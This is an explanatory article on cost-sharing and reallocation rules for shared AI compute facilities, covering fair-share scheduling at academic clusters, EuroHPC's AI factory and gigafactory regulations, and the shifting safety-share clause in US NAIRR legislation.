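# Cost-sharing and reallocation rules for shared AI compute and evaluation facilities

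## How the cost and use of a shared facility are divided

A shared AI facility is a computing or testing centre with more than one funder, user group or purpose. Governments, universities and companies build such centres together because the processors cost more than most single users can afford, and because one machine can serve many kinds of work, including training new models, running them for scientists and testing them for dangerous behaviour. The partners have to agree on who pays for what and who gets how much machine time. They usually do so before the machine starts running, but needs change later. A facility meant for industry may face a sudden demand for safety testing, or time reserved for safety researchers may go unused while other users queue. Whether the partners can then reallocate capacity depends on the kind of rule they chose and whose consent they need to change it.

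### What the money pays for

A facility consists mainly of processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that carry out many calculations at once. It also has racks, cooling, storage, a fast internal network and a large power supply. Some facilities add secure environments, which are physical or digital areas with strict controls on who may enter and what data may leave. Facilities also need administrators to keep the machine running and engineers to help researchers adapt their programs to it.

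A shared facility's capital cost covers building and equipping it, and its operating cost covers the electricity, repairs and salaries needed to run it. Different parties often pay these two costs. The Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence, at Harvard University, owns a large academic AI cluster (a group of linked computers). Under its guidelines for the academic year 2024–25, the institute pays to install the hardware, including rack-level power, cooling and networking. Harvard's schools pay the operating expenses under memoranda of understanding, typically according to where each researcher holds a main appointment and how much of the cluster that researcher uses. If computing time moves from a lab in one school to a lab in another, the operating costs therefore move too, but the capital cost stays with the institute. When one building or power line serves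 every purpose at once, metering can't show how much of its cost each purpose caused, a problem that dam planners faced long before computer centres did.

Machine time has its own unit, the GPU-hour: one processor used for one hour. A facility with 5,000 processors, available 90 per cent of the year, can supply

5,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 39,420,000

or about 39.4 million GPU-hours. One percentage point of that is 394,200 GPU-hours, as much as 45 processors deliver if they never stop. The sum treats all processors as equal, which they seldom are. In July 2026 the computing centre at Michigan State University began to count an hour on a V100, an older chip, as half an hour on the newer H200, as ICER's *Tuning FairShare Priority Calculation* (2026) records. Any rule that promises "ten per cent" therefore needs a second rule about what the ten per cent is a share of.

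### Five kinds of rule

The simplest rule is to allocate time in proportion to money paid. A Harvard professor who covers 5 per cent of the Kempner Institute's hardware purchase in a given year receives a credit for 5 per cent of the computing power bought. The credit lasts as long as the equipment works, which the institute expects to be five years. Contributors bear part of the loss if equipment fails after the warranty ends. For example, if 8 of 144 GPUs fail, the 5 per cent applies to the remaining 136. The minimum contribution is $300,000, and contributing increases a professor's share of computing time without giving them priority over other users.

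A second kind of rule gives each programme a fixed percentage. For fiscal 2026, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) had 320 million units of computing time available on its Kestrel machine. The Department of Energy's renewable-energy office allocates 85 per cent of that time (272 million units) and the laboratory allocates 15 per cent (48 million). A fixed percentage, if strict, both guarantees and limits a programme's share. A programme with 15 per cent keeps all of it in a year when it needs only 5 per cent, and gets no more in a year when it needs 40.

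A floor guarantees one purpose a minimum share, say 10 per cent, and lets that purpose compete for more. How much time other users lose to a floor depends almost entirely on whether they may use the guaranteed time when nobody claims it, which drafters can easily forget to specify. Some facilities set a ceiling instead. Empire AI, a computing consortium of ten universities and research institutions in New York State, lets no member occupy more than 96 of the 192 GPUs on its first cluster at one time, according to Arias in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model*. This leaves at least half the cluster for the other nine members together, but it guarantees nothing to any one of them, since two large members could fill the cluster between them.

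Priority in the queue determines who goes first, but not how much time each user gets overall. The strong form of priority is pre-emption, in which the operator takes time already assigned to one user and gives it to another. Several laboratories at Harvard Medical School bought their own GPU nodes (individual computers in a cluster) and let others run jobs on them. When an owner needs the hardware, the scheduler cancels other users' jobs and puts them back in the queue. According to the school's *O2 GPU Re-Queue Partition*, this can happen "at any time without any warning and multiple times".

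The last of the five approaches is to award time case by case, as ACCESS does for US researchers applying to use machines that the National Science Foundation (NSF) largely funds. Reviewers judge the largest requests on merit, regardless of how much time is available. If the recommended awards far exceed the supply, a formula then cuts large awards more than small ones and favours projects with NSF grants. Smaller projects receive credits, half at the start and half after a progress report, and exchange them for time on a particular machine if its operator agrees. This approach is the most flexible of the five when awards are made, but it is fairly rigid afterwards because researchers cannot move credits between projects and forfeit any left unused when the project ends. ACCESS typically decides small and medium requests within two weeks, but takes the largest only twice a year.

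Most facilities combine several of these methods. The Kempner Institute allocates percentages by group, sells extra shares, and has a committee that grants reservations case by case.

### Where a rule is written, and who can change it

The same 10 per cent share can be set in a statute, a contract, a board's policy or software settings, and where it is set matters at least as much as its size. If it is set in a statute, only the legislature can change it. The agency that runs the machine may ask for a change but cannot make one, which protects the beneficiary from the operator but also stops the operator from responding quickly.

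Each party to a contract must agree to a change or be compensated for a breach. Contributors to the Kempner cluster sign a form that makes the terms binding, so the institute could not simply cancel a share that a professor has paid for. This protection is limited, because the institute alone decides when to retire equipment, and a contributor's credit shrinks as equipment is retired.

A board, or a committee it appoints, can change board policy. The Kempner Institute (2023) gave 80 per cent of its cluster to faculty and their laboratories, 12 per cent to graduate students and 8 per cent to research fellows, in guidelines approved on 29 September 2023. On 14 June 2024, it approved a new division that cut the share for faculty as a whole to 76 per cent, raised the fellows' share to 11 per cent, gave undergraduates 1 per cent and left graduate students at 12 per cent. Some boards also need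 approval from another body. For example, the team that maintains the ACCESS policies needs the NSF's approval.

Scheduler settings are the easiest to change. A scheduler is the program that decides which waiting job runs next, and an administrator can alter its weights by editing a configuration file. Empire AI, for example, has changed its scheduling while still giving each member an equal allocation of time. Harrison describes the changes in *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption*. At first, one institution each week had priority on 12 of the 13 nodes. The operators cut that to 6, partly because most jobs used only one node. From 1 September 2025 they abolished the priority week and put every queue under fair-share scheduling, the method described below.

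An operator can change what a promised share is worth without changing the share itself, even though the lower levels are meant only to carry out the higher ones. When Michigan State halved the weight of the V100, its users were counted as having consumed half as much as before relative to H200 users. They moved up the queue, and no committee had to revise anyone's percentage. A funder who wants to protect a purpose therefore has reason to check the accounting rules as well as the promised share.

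### Hard partitions and fair-share scheduling

A partition is a block of nodes with its own scheduling policy. It is hard if outsiders cannot use it even when it is idle. Suppose the 5,000-processor facility reserves 500 processors for safety research in a hard partition, and the safety researchers use them for 30 per cent of the available time. The researchers always find a machine ready, but about 2.8 million GPU-hours a year go unused.

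Fair-share scheduling is meant to avoid that waste. Each group has a target share, and the scheduler compares the target with what the group has recently used. The share is not a ration that runs out. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, the documentation of the widely used scheduler Slurm, explains that jobs from groups below their target go first, while jobs from groups above it run when the machine would otherwise sit idle. The classic formula, which the University of Surrey's *Job priority and “Fairshare”* sets out, is

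f = 2^(−U/S)

where S is the group's promised fraction of the machine and U is the fraction it has actually used, with older use counting for less. Take a group with a 12 per cent share. If it has used nothing lately, its score is 1. If it has used exactly 12 per cent the score is 0.5, and at 24 per cent it is 0.25. (Slurm's newer default method computes the score differently, to the same end.)

The scheduler then multiplies the fair-share score by a weight and adds points for other factors, such as waiting time. At Empire AI the weights are 50,000 for fair-share, 10,000 for waiting time and 5,000 for job size, so between two jobs of equal size, the longest wait can offset a gap of at most 0.2 in the fair-share score.

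The Kempner cluster uses both methods, one inside the other. The institute bought its own partitions on the larger cluster that Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences runs, and FASRC's *Kempner Institute Partitions* describes them as open only to approved Kempner users. That is the hard boundary. Within it, fair-share governs, and for 2024–25 the institute set these targets:

- 70 per cent for the institute's directors and investigators, and for associate faculty who had contributed money to the cluster
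- 6 per cent for associate faculty who had not contributed
- 11 per cent for research fellows
- 12 per cent for graduate students
- 1 per cent for undergraduates in its research programmes who work in laboratories without access of their own

Given the number of laboratories in each group, a contributing laboratory received roughly three times the share of a non-contributing one. These figures may be out of date. The Kempner Institute's current *Governance & Fairshare* page confirms that fair-share still applies but gives no percentages. The Faculty's computing staff also now list a separate pool for some medical-school researchers, which was not part of the 2024–25 division.

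The Kempner Institute describes the shares as guaranteed "averaged over a period of several months", and its handbook, *Fair Use and Prioritization Policies*, explains that users should not expect exactly their share at every moment. The length of the averaging period is configurable. Edmon (2022), in *Question about fair share*, gave the half-life of past use on Harvard's cluster as 30 days, so use from 90 days ago counts for an eighth as much as current use. At Aalto University in Finland the half-life is 14 days, and use from 90 days ago counts for almost nothing.

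This works well for a group that always has jobs waiting, but much less well for one that needs the machine rarely and urgently, as a team testing a new model before release might. Such a team does not save up its unused months. It returns with the best possible score but still has to wait for running jobs to finish, which can take three to five days on Aalto's cluster. Aalto Scientific Computing's *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters* explains that operators cannot keep the machine fully used and also have processors always standing by, and that they do not clear space for anyone's deadline. Pre-emption would remove most of the wait, but only for users who have written their programs to save their work and resume. Aalto keeps it optional because newcomers find such programs hard to write.

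### Reallocation and its obstacles

Reallocation means moving machine time, money or staff from one purpose to another after the first division. Fair-share does a little of this every hour, as groups use each other's idle time. Larger moves need a decision. The three purposes that matter most here are safety research, capability work and evaluation. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Capability work aims to make them able to do more, including in science and industry. Evaluation tests a system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. One project can serve all three purposes. For example, a team that trains a model to find security flaws in software, in order to measure the danger and repair the flaws, also ends up with a more capable model. Any rule that reserves time for safety research has to allow for this overlap.

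Statutes and public funders' conditions can legally restrict who receives time on a shared facility. After a July 2025 NSF notice, ACCESS stopped processing requests from researchers without an institution and closed the accounts of users with certain foreign associations. An operator could not have offered either group time, even on idle processors.

Contracts can tie equipment to one use or one set of users for its whole life. To avoid this, the Kempner Institute considers outside money only if the donor places no limit on who may use the equipment or what they may use it for. It presumably loses some donors as a result.

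Technical limits and security rules can both restrict which projects can use a shared facility. Harvard's computing staff split some of their GPUs into slices with 20 gigabytes of memory each, which suit quick tests but are little use for training a large model. The Kempner Institute's *Kemper Research Fellow Grant Guidelines* (2026) prohibit using the cluster for data at Harvard's security level 3 or above and, with some exceptions, for projects that rely on data the researchers cannot release. An evaluation built on secret test questions would probably have to run elsewhere, even if the cluster had free processors.

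The last obstacle is access to engineers. Kempner engineers support special projects that the institute approves. Affiliated faculty who have not contributed to the cluster may only consult them, and contributors who want help with a whole project must find money for the engineers' salaries. A committee can reassign a thousand processors in an afternoon, but a group that has never run a job on that scale may need months, and help from engineers outside the group, before it can use them.

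## European supercomputers and AI gigafactories, where time follows money by law

The European Union allocates time on its shared supercomputers in proportion to money paid, much as the Kempner Institute does for professors who contribute to its cluster, but the EU does so by law. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is in charge and buys the machines jointly with national governments, placing them in computing centres across the EU. Its members are the Union, the countries that have joined (the Participating States) and some private members. All its operating machines ranked among the world's 500 most powerful in November 2026, with one, JUPITER, in the top ten, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

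A Governing Board, on which the Union and the Participating States vote, sets the conditions of access within the limits of Council Regulation 2021/1173, the founding law of July 2021. Only the Council of the European Union, made up of national ministers, can amend that law. To do so, the Council needs a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and must consult the European Parliament.

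### How the founding law divides machine time

Article 17 of the law (published on EUR-Lex) makes the Union's share of time on each machine "directly proportional" to its share of the cost. For the most powerful machines, that means the total cost of ownership (purchase plus operation), and the Union can pay for and claim at most 50 per cent. The limit is 35 per cent for mid-range machines and for machines built mainly for industry, though only the purchase price counts for the industrial machines. The host country or countries get the remaining time.

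These percentages are hard to change. The Union keeps its percentage if more countries join the hosting group later. If the host upgrades the equipment, the Union keeps the same percentage for the life of the machine.

The board has much more freedom inside the Union's share. It normally allocates time through open calls and peer review, free of charge to public-sector users and to small firms doing their own innovation. It can depart from peer review for projects it considers strategic for the Union. It must monitor how much time each country and category of user receives, and it may "re-adapt" the amounts per category without asking the Council.

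Companies that use the Union's computing time for commercial purposes pay market prices, and together they may receive at most 20 per cent of that time on each machine. Where the Union holds half of a machine's time, the limit is 10 per cent of the total. The limit does not apply to the states' time.

An emergency clause is the quickest way to reallocate computing time. If the Union asks, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access for work that the Union considers essential for health, climate or other emergency services, for crisis management, or for its own security and defence. The board writes the procedure in advance but does not vote on each request. An urgent test of a dangerous AI model could plausibly count as security work, although the clause does not mention AI.

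Open-science rules, which the board defines in detail, require all users except small firms working on their own innovations to share the knowledge they gain. This could cause trouble for evaluators, because a team that tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon may have good reasons not to publish everything it finds.

### The AI factories amendment of 2024

In September 2023 the Commission announced that European start-ups would be able to train AI models on EuroHPC's machines. The founding law did not provide for this, so the Commission proposed an amendment on 24 January 2024 (Austrian Parliament, database of EU papers). The Council adopted it on 17 June, and it took effect on 9 July (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2024/1732*). This fairly uncontroversial change of purpose took five and a half months from proposal to effect.

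The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) created a new class of machine, the AI-optimised supercomputer, and a new kind of centre, the AI factory. An AI factory combines such a computer with a data centre and staff who help start-ups and researchers use it. The Union may pay up to half the purchase cost and up to half the operating cost, which includes support services. It receives computing time in proportion to its share of the total cost, up to 50 per cent.

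In the amendment, ministers also removed three limits on upgrades. Previously, a host could upgrade a machine only once, had to apply between one and three years after its selection, and could spend no more than 30 per cent of the original purchase cost. An upgrade can serve a new purpose without reallocating existing users' time.

This amendment requires the AI-optimised computers to serve primarily the "development, testing, evaluation and validation" of large general-purpose models and new AI applications, along with certain scientific work. It sets no percentage for any of these uses, so a centre would seem to comply whether it spent 95 per cent of its time on development and 5 per cent on evaluation or the reverse. The factories must also cooperate with the EU's separate network of testing and experimentation facilities.

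Only proposals for developing "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with Union values are eligible for time on these machines. This condition excludes some projects but reserves no time for research on making models trustworthy. On a strict reading, it could also exclude an outside team that wants to test another company's model, since that team is not developing AI. That reading would fit badly with the reference to evaluation. The board could presumably settle the point in its access conditions.

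### Seventeen per cent of a gigafactory

The next step was the AI gigafactory, a much larger kind of centre. The largest AI factory has about 25,000 advanced AI chips, while a gigafactory might have more than 100,000 and cost €3–5 billion to build and operate, according to the Council of the European Union's summary of the negotiations, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). At that price, the Commission wanted private companies to pay most of the cost.

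The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) set the terms for gigafactories in January 2026 by adding Article 12b to the founding law. A consortium of companies, possibly including public bodies, builds and runs the gigafactory. Under paragraph 5, the Union pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure or commits to buying machine time worth the same amount. One or more Participating States must at least match the Union's money. The consortium pays the rest of the capital cost and all the operating costs.

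Paragraph 13 then ties time to money. The Union and the states each receive access time in direct proportion to what they contributed to the capital cost, or to the time they agreed to buy. Suppose the computing infrastructure costs €4 billion and the states match the Union exactly:

- Union: 0.17 × €4 billion = €680 million, for 17 per cent of the time
- Participating States: €680 million, for 17 per cent of the time
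- Consortium: €2.64 billion plus all operating costs, for the remaining 66 per cent

Now suppose that evaluation needs 10 per cent of the whole machine, and that all of it has to come from the Union's time. It would take

10 ÷ 17 = 0.588

or about 59 per cent of the Union's entitlement. With 100,000 processors available 90 per cent of the year, the machine supplies 788.4 million GPU-hours. The Union's part is 134 million, evaluation would use 78.8 million, and about 55 million would remain for every other user whom the Union wants to serve. The same need is easier to meet on the older machines, where the Union can hold a larger share.

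| Kind of machine | Cost that determines the Union's time | Union's largest share | Part of that share needed for 10% of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end, quantum or AI-optimised | Total cost of ownership | 50% | 20% |
| Mid-range | Purchase and operation | 35% | 29% |
| Industrial | Purchase only | 35% | 29% |
| Gigafactory | Capital cost of the computing infrastructure | 17% | 59% |

The figure of 17 per cent for gigafactories assumes that the Union pays towards the hardware. This is a good bargain for the Union, because its time follows its share of the capital cost while the consortium pays for electricity and staff. If the Union buys time instead, its share depends on the price. According to the Council of the European Union's note, negotiators set the limit by value to account for the operating costs that access causes, and a price that includes those costs buys fewer hours.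 Suppose, as an invented figure, that five years of operation cost €2 billion and that the price of time has to recover the full €6 billion of capital and operating costs over those years. The Union's €680 million would then buy 11.3 per cent of the machine's time, and evaluation that took 10 per cent of the machine's time would use 88 per cent of the Union's share.

The arrangement lasts at least five years under paragraph 12, counted from the start of operations if the Union owns part of the hardware. A substantial upgrade extends it. If the Union's part of the hardware later passes to the consortium, the consortium compensates the Union for that part's remaining value with machine time.

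### Ways to adjust the division

Most of the flexibility in Article 12b concerns the Union's own 17 per cent share of time. Under paragraph 14, the Governing Board sets the conditions for using that share and may write specific rules for security-related projects and projects strategic for the Union. The board could probably use either category to give evaluation 10 per cent of the machine's total time. This would need a qualified majority, which means the Union plus at least 55 per cent of the participating EU countries, together holding at least 65 per cent of the population of all participating EU countries. That threshold is demanding, but a board vote is still quicker than new legislation.

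The board would have to balance evaluation against other claims on the Union's time. Paragraph 15 requires it to reserve computing resources for EU-funded research and innovation projects, with guaranteed availability and priority in the queue. This is the closest Article 12b comes to setting a minimum share, but the paragraph does not fix its size. A safety project with a grant from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, could use the reserved time, and so could a project to build a more capable model. If the board reserved half the Union's time for funded research, 8.5 per cent of the machine's time would be left. That is less than evaluation needs in the example, unless some evaluators had EU grants and could use the reserved time.

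Paragraph 16 is a limited tool for reallocation. The board must monitor how much of the Union's time each type of user receives and correct any significant imbalance between those shares and demand. However, the paragraph defines the types of users by citing a passage about where users live or have their seat, not what they do. The drafters may have meant the next passage, which lists public bodies, industrial users and small firms. Even on that reading, the board compares shares with demand, so it has no imbalance to correct if few evaluators apply, whether because few exist or because they do not know how to use such a machine.

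States can give the Union some of their own time under paragraph 10. If the states in the example gave up a quarter of theirs, the Union would have 21.25 per cent of the machine, and evaluation would need 47 per cent of that. Giving time is voluntary, does not count as a contribution, and is limited to time the states have not already committed. The Union must use this time primarily for start-ups and small firms, so evaluation would benefit mostly indirectly, if those firms moved to it and freed some of the Union's original share.

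A state can also pay more at the outset. The Union's contribution is limited to 17 per cent, but the states must "at least" match it, so they can contribute more. A government that wanted 10 per cent of the time on the €4 billion machine for evaluation could add €400 million and receive that time under paragraph 13. It would have to decide early, because the contract for each gigafactory, called a hosting agreement, specifies the contributions and the corresponding time.

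The public funders have little power over the consortium's 66 per cent. Each gigafactory has a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that pay for it. Under paragraph 18, the consortium needs this body's prior approval for a few decisions, including a "significant change in the strategic purpose" of the gigafactory. The body can therefore block such a change, but it cannot impose one on the consortium. The Regulation does not define a significant change, so a consortium that decided to use a third of its time for safety testing might need permission.

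Article 12b does not name safety research or the evaluation of AI systems as a use of machine time, and the word "evaluation" appears in it only for the assessment of bids. The only AI projects it singles out are European ones that develop open frontier models, meaning highly capable models that others may use widely. Under paragraph 11, the Union may give these projects free machine time, and EuroHPC would choose them through an EU-wide competition. Their work is on capabilities, although outside researchers could later study the models.

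The emergency clause in the founding law probably does not cover a gigafactory in which the Union buys time but owns no part of the machine. The clause applies to EuroHPC supercomputers, which EuroHPC by definition owns or co-owns. Article 12b has no emergency clause of its own. The rules on security projects under paragraph 14 could serve a similar purpose if the board wrote them before an emergency arose.

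Evaluators from outside Europe face a further obstacle in gigafactories, where the Union's time is reserved for users based in the EU or in countries associated with certain EU programmes. On the older machines, the board may grant time to organisations from any country in justified cases. To use a gigafactory, an American testing organisation would have to go through a European partner or buy time from the consortium, and the public governance body would have to approve the purchase if it raised security concerns.

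### What the Council and Parliament disagreed about

The Commission sent its gigafactory proposal to the Council on 15 July 2025, and the Council adopted the Regulation on 16 January 2026. A Council working party met six times on the proposal. A Council paper published by the Austrian Parliament (2025) recommended adopting the Regulation by written procedure, in which governments vote without a meeting. The European Parliament, which had no veto, gave its opinion on 17 December 2025 and asked to be consulted again if the Council meant to change the proposal substantially.

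The European Parliament's opinion, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), differs from the adopted law on several points that affect who gets machine time. Parliament wanted any Horizon Europe money in a gigafactory to buy time exclusively for research projects. The Council let the Union choose between hardware and time, whichever programme the money comes from, and kept only the reserve of unspecified size for funded research. Parliament also wanted priority access for small firms and research organisations, including non-profit ones. The Council did not adopt this proposal, which might have helped independent safety groups, many of which are small.

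Parliament was more concerned about idle capacity, and asked the board to monitor how fully each gigafactory is used and report on this regularly. The adopted law requires the organisation that hosts the gigafactory to send the board an annual audit report and data on the use of the Union's time. These data don't cover the 66 per cent of time that the consortium controls in the example, so a funder looking for spare capacity to reallocate would not see how most of the machine is used.

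Parliament and the Council also differed on who should decide. In Parliament's text, states' votes on each gigafactory depended on how much they contributed to it, and every decision, including those on the conditions of access, needed 75 per cent of all votes. The Council kept that method only for decisions about the public governance bodies, and let all participating EU countries set the conditions of access by the qualified majority described above. Countries that pay nothing towards a gigafactory can therefore vote on how the Union uses its time there. That seems reasonable for time that EU taxpayers have paid for, but it also means that a proposal for an evaluation reserve would have to win over more governments.

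Parliament also wanted to keep organisations from non-participating countries out of the consortia unless the Commission made an exception, while the Council chose to restrict them only where they threatened the Union's interests. Parliament would have capped the EU's total contribution to EuroHPC at €3.97 billion, and the Council settled on €4.12 billion.

Safety was a minor theme even in Parliament's version. In its preamble, Parliament warned that the next generation of models might present "new societal risks" and referred to developing them "safely". The Council's preamble contains neither phrase. Parliament did not propose reserving a share of time for safety research or evaluation, so the Council did not reject such a proposal.

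In the same Regulation, the Council of the European Union also amended the purpose of EuroHPC's supercomputers. The 2021 law required their use to "focus on civilian applications". The Council deleted those words in 2026, and Parliament's text had dropped them too. No funder's percentage changed, but work that once fell outside that focus can now compete for time on the machines.

### The call for bids

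EuroHPC has not yet selected any gigafactories. The call opened on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). EuroHPC and 18 EU countries will jointly buy computing time from up to seven projects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The price of that time will therefore matter in the way described above.

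The call has two lots, and each project has two phases. Up to four medium-sized projects can each receive as much as €100 million from the EU in the first phase and €400 million in the second. Up to three larger projects can each receive up to twice those amounts. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the medium-sized projects must start with at least as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now, and then triple that number. The larger projects must eventually have at least four times as many as that factory has now.

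The EU would contribute €5 billion if all seven projects go ahead, but only €1 billion of that is in the first phase. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) likewise describes roughly €1 billion as committed. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which the governments and Parliament have not yet agreed, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, a second-hand account of reporting by the Reporter portal.

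The EU's share of computing time follows its share of the funding, so a shortfall in EU money would also reduce public access. Suppose one of the larger projects has a capital cost of about €5.9 billion, of which the EU's full €1 billion would cover 17 per cent. If the EU paid only the first €200 million and the consortium found other money to finish the machine, the EU's share would fall to 3.4 per cent. The EU would keep the hours it had paid for, but it could not supply 10 per cent of the machine's time for evaluation even if it turned away all its other users.

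Bidders also have doubts about the gigafactories. Fakti.bg reports industry complaints that few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, and that the public money covers only the AI chips, not buildings, networks, software or staff. The critics also object to a technical requirement to divide computing resources equally between training models and using them, because they estimate current demand at about 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for use. Article 12b avoids this kind of fixed split by purpose, and industry already considers the split out of date, although no gigafactory has been built yet. Evaluation consists largely of running finished models, so it would presumably fall in the half set aside for use, where the critics expect most of the competition.

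EuroHPC has moved the deadline for bids several times. It was originally 12 November 2026. In October, having received no bids, EuroHPC extended it to 3 December, according to the headline of Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that by 9 November the December date applied only to the larger projects, and medium-sized ones had until 4 February 2027. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, called the delay "very regrettable" but said governments had asked for time to organise their financing and contracts. An earlier, informal call had drawn 77 proposals, so the difficulty seems to be getting several governments and companies to commit billions together.

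EuroHPC has since extended the deadline for the larger projects again, to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Until EuroHPC signs the hosting agreements, it can ask for a clause that sets aside part of the Union's time for evaluation, or one that lets the Union buy more time at a known price. After that, it would need the consortium's consent to add either clause. Operations must begin within 18 months of signature, so a gigafactory whose contract is signed in mid-2027 may not open until the end of 2028.

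## The US National AI Research Resource and a share for safety in law

EU law ties machine time to funding and reserves none for safety. Members of the US Congress have proposed a bill that would reserve time for safety and related work, regardless of who paid for the machines. It would govern the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), through which the National Science Foundation (NSF) gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and AI models mostly owned by other organisations. NAIRR has run as a pilot since January 2024. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and the replacement text drafted for a House committee in June 2026 contains no share for safety.

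### A pool of other organisations' machines

A task force authorised by Congress recommended NAIRR in January 2023, and the pilot began under President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order, but the pilot continued, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. After two years, the pilot had partnered with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors and supported more than 600 research teams, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the total after two and a half years at about 900 research teams and educators.

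Bruch's article, published on 1 September 2026, announced that NSF had awarded $35 million over five years ($7 million a year) for a NAIRR operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre's listed duties are to run a national web portal, support and train users, and coordinate the organisations that supply computing. They don't include buying processors. NSF describes the centre as an "operational backbone" that works with resource providers. The centre can match projects to machines but can't reassign machines owned by other organisations.

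The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals left many decisions to the owners of the machines and services. Each resource had its own eligibility rules, and reviewers had to follow them when assigning projects. Some federal facilities restricted access, so applicants had to list the citizenship of each team member who needed an account. They also had to declare export-controlled code, proprietary data and private health information. A team that expected to produce something it could sell had to work directly with an owner that could accommodate this. All results had to be open and publishable, which could deter some evaluators, as the EU's open-science rules could.

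Time that one project gives up is useful to another only if the second project meets the terms of the machine's owner. Suppose a pool contains 10 million GPU-hours a year, and a law reserves 20 per cent of it, or 2 million GPU-hours, for safety research. If owners allow safety projects only on machines that supply 4 million of the pool's hours, the reserved share takes half the time on those machines from other users and none on the rest.

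The pilot was more flexible over time. Projects in the first call were expected to finish within six months, so if start dates are spread evenly through the year, about a sixth of the committed time becomes available each month. A new priority could take effect at the next call. The first call already emphasised projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with work in healthcare, the environment and education considered "secondarily". That priority could be set or dropped without a statute.

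Pooling also makes the total supply uncertain, because companies can give less next year and agencies contribute only as far as their own programmes allow. A guaranteed share of the pool is therefore a fraction of whatever they decide to provide.

### The clause in the 2025 bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (H.R. 2385) on 26 March 2025. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required NSF to establish a permanent NAIRR within a year of enactment. A new office inside NSF would have supervised it, and a non-governmental operator would have run it day to day.

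Section 5604(b)(3) gave that office, acting through the operator's director, three duties in allocating computing time:

- to consider how far the access relates to "privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation, and trustworthiness" of AI systems, or to "other topics that demonstrate that a project is in the public interest"
- to ensure that "a significant percentage of the annual allotment of computational resources" goes to projects "the primary focus of which is related to any of the topics" in that list
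- to consider projects on those topics "on a priority basis" when demand exceeds supply

Because of the reference to the public interest, the other two duties apply to any topic on the list. A project on crop disease or cancer could therefore count towards the share even if it had nothing to do with AI safety.

The bill also let the NSF office, through the operator, set a schedule of fees and keep the income for NAIRR. The schedule had to include a free tier "based on appropriated funds and anticipated costs and demand" and keep research as NAIRR's primary purpose. Users who needed more than the free or subsidised tier provided could buy extra at a price based on cost, and prices could differ between types of user, for example universities and small businesses.

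It isn't clear whether the "annual allotment" includes purchased time. If users receive 6 million GPU-hours free and buy another 4 million, a 20 per cent share is 2 million hours if purchases count and 1.2 million if they don't. Safety researchers would lose most from the smaller figure if companies bought most of the paid time for capability work.

The bill authorised no specific sum but allowed NAIRR to accept private donations of cash, services and property. CRA, an association of computing researchers, called this concerning in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). Without new money from Congress, NSF would have to take NAIRR's costs from its other programmes, and CRA thought donations were unlikely to make up the difference. The free tier depends on appropriated funds, so it could shrink to almost nothing even if the operator still gave a significant percentage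 of it to safety.

### How the share came and went

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024) contained the same "significant percentage" clause when Senator Martin Heinrich introduced it in July 2023. In September 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren offered a complete replacement text for that Congress's House bill. This text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024), did not include the share. It made the other two duties optional, so that NSF "may" weigh the listed topics and "may" give them priority. It also authorised $430 million a year for fiscal years 2025 to 2030, a total of $2.58 billion. The 2025 bill restored the share and the two duties but authorised no money.

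The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), a draft dated 22 June 2026, has no share for safety, no priority for it and no duty to consider it when allocating time. The draft also drops support for the testing and evaluation of AI systems, which was one of NAIRR's four purposes in the 2025 bill, and the process for auditing research on safety and ethical grounds. It keeps a duty on NSF's director to review NAIRR's resources for safety concerns, and training for new users that covers safety among other subjects.

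| Text | Share for the listed topics | Priority for them when time is short | Money authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, July 2023 | "Significant percentage" | Required | None |
| House substitute, September 2024 | None | Optional | $430 million a year |
| House bill, March 2025 | "Significant percentage" | Required | None |
| House substitute, June 2026 draft | None | None | None |

The 2026 draft keeps the fee schedule and free tier, with NSF's director in control of both. It allows a permanent NAIRR only if the director finds that the pilot succeeded, and it removes the committee of agencies that would have advised the operator on allocation. The Department of Energy, which owns some of the country's largest supercomputers, would support NAIRR only "as practicable and appropriate". Under this text, NSF could still give safety research half of the computing time, or none of it.

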